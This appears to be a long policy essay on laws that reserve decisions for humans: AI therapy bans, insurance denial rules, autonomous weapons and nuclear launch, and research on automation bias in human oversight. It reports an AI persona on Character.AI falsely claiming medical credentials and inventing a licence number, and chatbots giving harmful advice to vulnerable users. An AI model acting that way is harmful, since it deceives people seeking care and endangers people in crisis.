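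Title rules are easier to write and have spread faster. California's Assembly Bill 489, passed in 2025, forbids companies to let an AI system use certain terms, letters or phrases to imply that it is a licensed health care provider. The licensing boards enforce it, as Helms (2025) explained to one of them in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. These laws commonly prohibit false claims about licensed services, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

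Practice rules are harder to write for therapy than for surgery, because therapy is mostly talk, and friends and priests also comfort people. A chatbot company could also challenge such rules as unconstitutional limits on speech, because in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the US Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. The company would first have to show that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's death, said she was not prepared to rule that it was so early in the case.

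### The Illinois therapy law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025 and pulls both levers. Its central clause forbids any individual or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed individual conducts it. A separate clause limits what licensed therapists may hand to AI in their own practices:

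| Task | What AI may do |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | All of it |
| Therapy notes and client records | All of it, but only with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Tracking progress in anonymised data | The analysis, subject to a professional's review |
| Treatment plans and recommendations | A draft, which a professional must review and approve |
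| Therapeutic decisions | Nothing independently |
| Therapeutic communication with the client | Nothing |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Nothing |

The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. Treatment plans are under a sign-off reservation, so AI may draft them if the therapist approves them. Conversation with the client is under a performance reservation, so the therapist must conduct it personally and may not delegate it to AI, even under supervision. The Act defines that conversation broadly enough to include reassuring someone in distress.

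The ban on detecting emotions is stranger, because it applies even with a human's approval. A therapist apparently can't run a transcript through a tool that flags signs of worsening depression, even as a second opinion. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003 notes that the Act's definition of AI could cover simple if-then rules, and that the ban might apply to ordinary moderation filters in online communities run by mental health professionals.

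To get consent, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. The law's text applies this duty only when the session is recorded or transcribed, so a therapist who types up her own notes and has a model tidy them seems to need no consent. Helms and levon003, however, describe the duty as covering supporting tasks in general.

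The Act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its limits on AI don't seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the list would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature almost certainly didn't intend.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". It defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, so levon003's conclusion that spiritual chatbots remain legal is doubtful, at least under that exemption. Peer support must come from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction, which also rules out a chatbot.

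The self-help exemption is much more useful to AI companies. It depends on what the product purports to be, so a law meant to regulate practice partly regulates titles instead. Companies that make general-purpose chatbots have a further argument. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and OpenAI could say that it doesn't provide ChatGPT for that purpose, even if thousands of people in Illinois use it that way every night.

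The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The Act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by product, user or conversation. An app with 50,000 users in Illinois could be fined up to $10,000 if they are counted by product, or up to $500 million if they are counted by user. The Act doesn't give clients a right to sue.

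Illinois's law prohibiting AI therapy is meant partly to protect "the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to the announcement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Illinois was unusually open about this motive, though the Act's purpose clause mentions only the protection of clients.

### The other six states

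Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. People often credit Illinois with the first ban, but Nevada's took effect a month earlier. The laws differ more than the label suggests, as the summaries in Helms's memo and in Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) show:

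| State | In force from | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist, programming it to do a therapist's work, or using it in a practice for more than administrative support |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy that no licensed person conducts, and AI that talks with a therapist's clients about their problems |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Companies offering mental health services that no mental health professional provides |
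| Tennessee | July 2026 | AI that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional, as an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | August 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and certain uses of AI by therapists |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Therapy that no licensed person conducts, and AI that makes therapeutic decisions or treatment plans independently |

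On this description, Tennessee controls only the use of the title. A chatbot there seems free to offer therapy if it openly denies being a therapist, so six states rather than seven have reserved some of the practice for humans.

A legislator told VTDigger's *What’s AI’s place in mental health care?* (2026) that the main aim of Vermont's law, one of the newer ones, was "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots", and the text largely keeps to that. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts peer supporters and even unlicensed psychotherapists as mental health professionals, so it comes closer than the Illinois law to reserving mental health work for humans as such, whatever their training.

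Vermont also lets these professionals use AI much more freely. They may use any AI tool that complies with federal health privacy law if they review and approve "any mental health services". These tools include software cleared by the Food and Drug Administration that a professional prescribes or recommends. The Act leaves unclear whether professionals must approve every message or can approve the tool in advance. Approving every message would prevent a chatbot from replying in real time, but with advance approval, the professional may never see what the tool tells the patient.

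Vermont also differs from Illinois by exempting studies that a research ethics or privacy board has approved and by letting private parties, as well as the attorney general, sue under its consumer protection law.

Vermont's House passed a stricter, more detailed version. According to the Vermont General Assembly's *Side-by-side summary* (2026), it would have added a chapter called "Artificial Intelligence in Regulated Professions" to the state's licensing laws, though the chapter's rules covered only mental health. Professionals could have used AI for scheduling, billing and records, but AI could not have diagnosed anyone or produced a treatment plan independently. The Senate removed the chapter and wanted a report on AI in all the regulated professions instead. Under the enacted law, a state advisory council is to report by 15 January 2027 on mental health professionals only.

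### California's veto

California nearly became the eighth state with such a law. Senate Bill 903 would have barred companies from marketing chatbots as therapists and kept AI from making therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional's assessment. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, and that Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Those margins exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the California legislature hasn't overridden one since about 1980.

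Several associations of therapists and a health workers' union backed the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, said it would protect consumers and keep professionals from being replaced by AI, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). The technology lobby TechNet objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools in a state where every county is short of behavioural health workers.

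Senator Steve Padilla's office acknowledged the shortage in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which said that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. TechNet's point is strongest for intake forms and reminders, where a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for triage, because software that decides who can wait may misjudge someone in crisis.

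Newsom signed the bill that forbids lawyers to delegate legal practice to AI, so the veto doesn't show that he opposes reservations in general. California still has its title rule and its older licensing laws. In January 2025 the state's attorney general advised that only humans can hold a licence to practise medicine there. But *SB 903 (Padilla)*, an April 2026 analysis of the bill by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, noted continuing concern about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists, despite recent legislation against such claims.

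### Denials that only a clinician may make

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, reserves one kind of health insurance decision for humans. Insurers often check whether a scan or an operation is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. They may use software in that review, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own history, not just data about groups.

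A law that reserves only denials of care for humans lets software approve care by itself, much like a benefits rule that reserves only rejections. That makes sense for patients, since a mistaken denial can leave someone without treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. The law should be easier to enforce than a ban on AI therapy, because each denial leaves a record and gives the patient a reason to complain.

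The rule covers only refusals on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer that refuses because the policy excludes a treatment doesn't need a clinician. The boundary between the two is less secure, because some refusals could plausibly be classed either way.

Other states have copied the idea with different wording. Texas forbids the firms that carry out these reviews from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial made on medical grounds and to exercise independent judgment, an attempt to stop doctors from approving batches of denials in seconds. None of these laws applies to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law keeps states from regulating those plans. Such plans cover roughly two-thirds of American workers with insurance through a job,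 according to the health research group KFF.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania used existing law to sue Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing service Character.AI, alleging the unlawful practice of medicine. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) sets out the claims. A state investigator opened an account and talked to a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Emilie said she had been to medical school, offered to assess the investigator for depression, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The governor's office called the suit the first of its kind in the country.

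The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Alston & Bird, a law firm, doubts that this will be enough given how specific Emilie's claims were. Both users and the company can create characters on the service, so the company could also argue that a user wrote Emilie's profile. That argument is weaker for the licence number if the model made it up during the conversation.

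The state has sued over the practice of medicine, but its best evidence concerns the title. Emilie gave a false licence number, which is a very clear misuse of the title. A ruling for the state might not settle the harder case of a character that says it is not a doctor and then carries out the same assessment.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits, but federal law lets a state keep enforcing its regulations. The main limit is that the state can't collect money outside the bankruptcy court. Pennsylvania could still seek an order against the company, though it isn't clear whether the state has pursued the case since the announcement. In December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales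 Auction* that a buyer had won the platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The buyer would also have to obey Pennsylvania's licensing law, whatever happens to the suit against Character.AI.

The therapy bans don't seem to have led to a widely reported penalty yet, but some companies have changed what they do. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health support, had blocked users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, seems to have needed only to change its chatbot's description, from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

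### The evidence on AI therapy

Chatbots can reduce symptoms, at least over a few weeks. In an early trial of 70 students by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), those who used Woebot, a chatbot that followed written scripts, became less depressed over two weeks than those who got an e-book. Anxiety fell about equally in both groups.

The more relevant trial, reported by Heinz and colleagues in 2025, tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

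The improvement was large, but the trial compared Therabot with no treatment. Staff also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times because a participant might be in danger and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. The trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot but weak evidence for an unsupervised one.

Spytska's 2025 trial compared a chatbot more directly with human therapists, assigning 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders to one or the other. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% with the therapist, depending on the scale, and by 30% to 35% with the chatbot. The therapists held three sessions a week, far more than most patients get, so the result is of little help in judging chatbots for people whose realistic alternative is a waiting list.

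Most evidence of harm concerns safety in a crisis. In 2025, Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy bots on messages from people with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. The models responded inappropriately at least about a fifth of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. Newer models may well do better. In 2023, shortly after deciding to close its human helpline, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, took down its chatbot Tessa because it had given weight-loss tips to people seeking help with eating disorders.

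The worst alleged harms involve products not sold as therapy. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to keep his plans from his family. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week. A law that covers only services offered as therapy would probably miss nearly all of these conversations.

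*Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bans. It says people in Illinois will keep using chatbots by themselves while the law removes the professionals who could make that safer. A psychologist there can't have a client practise social skills with a chatbot between sessions, however closely she monitors it. R Street adds that a life coach with no licence could guide a client through the same exercise. That claim is too strong, since a coach who offers to treat someone's anxiety is also offering therapy without a licence, but a coach who doesn't call the work treatment would be hard to catch.

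R Street seems right about supervised uses. Illinois forbids its licensed therapists the kind of arrangement used in Therabot's trial, where clinicians read the conversations. The claim that bans drive people to worse chatbots is plausible but untested. Testing it would require figures on what Ash's former users in Illinois did next, and some may have turned to a friend, a therapist or nobody. R Street also relies on licensing boards to punish therapists who let AI work unsupervised, which leaves out companies that employ no therapists. A ban on independent therapy bots covers those companies, and Vermont has shown that a state can have one and still allow supervised use.

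The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, a bill to amend the state's therapy law, proposes a narrower change. It would exempt research at academic medical centres if an ethics board approves the research, the software watches for crises in real time, and licensed professionals can intervene. AI could only supplement their care. The state would have to report on the results by July 2029, and the exemption would expire six months later.

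## Human control of lethal force and nuclear launch

A therapist in Illinois breaks a state law by letting AI talk to a client about the client's problems. No comparable US statute forbids the armed forces to let AI choose whom to kill. Federal contracting policy reserves combat for government employees, but that rule concerns contractors. The rules that do address machines are mostly policies, statements and drafts:

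| Measure | Kind of rule | What it reserves for humans | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, reissued 2023) | The Defense Department's own policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | The department |
| US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision | Congress |
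| US and Chinese leaders' statement, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government |
| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Proposal | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not law |
| UN expert group's draft, December 2025 | Proposal | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Not binding |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Contract | Choosing and attacking targets, where a weapon would otherwise rely on Anthropic's AI | The parties |

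### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether a human operator selects the targets. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

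The department has never formally defined that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Under it, a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit, and then launch a weapon that finds its own targets without a person approving each strike. If benefits law worked this way, an official who approved the criteria and switched on an AI agent would count as having exercised judgment over every letter it sent.

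The original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits.

The directive has more effect through its review process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the department develops it, and three must approve it again before the department fields it. They consider whether realistic tests support approval, whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and whether it will stop or seek an operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

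Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives the armed forces a reason to classify weapons as semi-autonomous, and the category is loosely defined. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. A hypothetical case in Just Security involves a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may attack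 the tanks individually, or whether doing so would count as choosing targets itself.

Software that compiles target lists weakens the distinction further. If an officer accepts an AI system's list and a missile flies to the coordinates, an operator has selected the target, and the missile counts as semi-autonomous even if the officer spent only five seconds on the list. The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation. A directive about weapon systems does little to restrict this use of AI, because it happens before anyone aims a weapon.

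Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. No report contradicts this, but the department hasn't said so directly. Some existing weapons could operate without a human, and only doctrine and policy keep an operator in charge of them.

### The revision of 2026

The 2023 directive was still in force when President Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI, according to a June report by Weaver (2026), *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. InternetUA reported that the Pentagon hadn't published a new version by late September.

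Meanwhile, the department has been preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. It requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027, according to a blog by the law firm Covington. In December an internal memo set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

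Congress could decide the matter itself instead of leaving it to the department. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The department would also have to log failures and near misses.

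These are requirements for oversight, so a weapon could meet them and still choose its own targets. The same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. For testing, it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Still, a statute would stop a defense secretary from dropping the review unilaterally, which is possible now.

### Nuclear launch

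The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. One safeguard it names is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. Because the provision is a statement of policy, it carries no penalty. It also assumes that a president makes the decision.

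In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China, meeting in Peru, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement. The statement isn't a treaty and provides no means of checking what either country's command system does. Biden left office two months later.

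Several members of Congress have tried to turn the principle into a prohibition. A 2023 bill by Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would categorically forbid the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association reports that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

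A ban covering only the launch decision would not protect the human role in the best-known case of someone preventing a nuclear disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors. Petrov had no authority to launch. His job was to assess the warning, and an AI system could take over that job without breaking a rule about who decides to launch. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covered such work by committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. But the review is a policy document that any administration can replace.

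### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The most detailed draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) from the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It would prohibit autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. For the others, it states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law. States should provide this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission,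 and that someone can switch it off in time.

Even this draft reserves for humans the decision about where and against what a weapon may operate, but not the later decision to make each strike. It covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and sets conditions for using them. Most of the detailed measures are only things states "should" do.

In September 2026, the US and Russia forced the removal from the UN text of a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. InternetUA reports that they also removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethical considerations. The changes came over about 15 hours in a closed session. The two countries had brought around ten lawyers each, and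 smaller delegations reportedly couldn't keep up.

The US and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Turkey's delegate took a similar position on the group's final report, denying that its references to control and human judgment create any new legal standard or require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, which partly supports these governments' view. But those laws place duties on people, and it may be hard to say who broke them when an unsupervised weapon selects the wrong target.

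Even so, support for a treaty grew. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that after the September session a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The UN secretary-general, the Pope and the International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted binding rules.

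The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The US had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed. Early in the week, a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. By Saturday the draft instead proposed an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 it still said that states would "negotiate" this instrument and that it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words. By 3:30 the draft said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on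 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome: two more years of discussion and no promise of binding rules.

Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. The US and Russia never joined either treaty, and they probably wouldn't join one on autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

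For a few months, a supplier's contract terms set the most specific limit on autonomous weapons in the US. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using Claude for two purposes, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans for either of the excluded uses, but that a company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

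On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

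A contract binds only its parties, and the customer can find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Under the published wording, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each strike, so that clause seems to add little to the directive. Anthropic's limit was stricter, but it wouldn't have stopped the military from using Claude to propose targets in Iran, as long as people approved them.

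The Pentagon's complaint about a company setting military policy is reasonable. It is also a good argument for Congress to set the limit, since otherwise the decision falls to whichever supplier accepts the department's terms.

### Speed, rivalry and error

Military officers object that human approval takes time and needs a working radio link. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and most governments already accept automatic defences for that case. Jamming is a harder problem. If a drone needs approval before it strikes, an enemy can disable it by cutting the link. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous, reportedly finds and attacks targets without contact with an operator, according to Just Security. A country that requires approval could lose battles to an opponent that doesn't.

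The argument is much weaker for planned strikes. Spending half an hour checking each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran would have taken 500 hours, or 63 people working one eight-hour shift. That is a small addition to the cost of bombing 1,000 places. A half-hour check would take too long for some moving targets, but not for buildings. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For fixed targets, that would be more a choice about staffing and tempo than a necessity.

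Errors also do more harm when a machine makes them quickly. In 2003, US Patriot batteries, which can engage missiles automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one in Iraq, killing three allied airmen. Humans make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment while acknowledging in the title that soldiers make mistakes. But a fault in shared software, unlike one crew's mistake, can appear in every drone that runs it on the same day. If two rivals both field weapons that can fire automatically, one side's error can draw return fire before either government knows that fighting has begun.

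The Red Cross's objection to letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions doesn't depend only on their accuracy. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who accepts this would keep humans in control even if they made more mistakes than machines, which would be hard to justify to the civilians who would die from those mistakes. The argument that machines could make errors or escalate conflicts is easier to defend, though it could weaken as they improve.

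Speed is a poor reason to give up human control of nuclear weapons. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little by launching faster, and a launch on a false alarm could kill millions. Countries whose weapons an enemy could destroy in a first strike have more reason to hurry. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to make retaliation possible if its leaders were dead, but reportedly left the final launch to duty officers in a bunker.

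## Whether the required human actually decides

Someone who approves whatever the machine proposes usually satisfies laws that require a human decision-maker. Those laws seem to assume that the human will act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly doubted a missile warning.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the overseeing these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and by helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. His evidence predates ChatGPT and came from older tools such as risk scores, but lawmakers still assume that people can provide this oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability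 Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as "quickly becoming the default answer" in US policy on government AI.

### Why people approve what the machine proposes

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed the bias to people's limited attention, since it is reasonable to give less of it to a system that is usually right.

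*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, and also to do nothing when the system raises no alarm. Requiring an official to make the final decision on each proposed termination of a benefit addresses only the first problem. If an AI agent fails to detect that a claimant is owed more money, it proposes nothing, so no official opens the file.

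A heavy caseload leaves human overseers less time to check each decision. Green gave the example of Google's automated bans on Gmail accounts, where the human overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to verify. An explanation from the AI doesn't reliably help. In one experiment that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Some reviewers never look at the underlying evidence. The DOGE employees who ended the humanities grants, for example, hadn't read the applications.

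Reviewers who rely on AI can lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but the doctors were experienced and had been using the AI for only a few months.

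Disagreeing with the machine can also be risky for the reviewer. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain in which civil servants give up some discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Once accepting the machine's recommendation becomes normal procedure, an official who accepts a bad recommendation has an excuse that an official who overrides a good one lacks.

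### Experiments with faulty advice

*Augmentation or erosion* recounts a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong this often might soon lose its users' trust.

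Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to stop them from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all were free to ignore the advice.

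In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved the expert's estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgment 38 times. Under time pressure, the experts didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger.

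*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a dermatology experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

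The citations seem to explain when the physicians caught CORA's errors and when they were misled. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The difference is large, though it rests on only 48 decisions.

Most such experiments compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. For a law that requires human sign-off, the more relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and the human sometimes does worse than the AI. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who reviewed its answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians kept a right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but they also rejected many of its correct answers.

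In an earlier trial with a similar result, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases in 2024. The median score was 76% for those who used a language model and 74% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Results like these weaken the competence argument for reservations, at least for written test questions. But even a person who is there mainly to be accountable should be able to spot a serious mistake.

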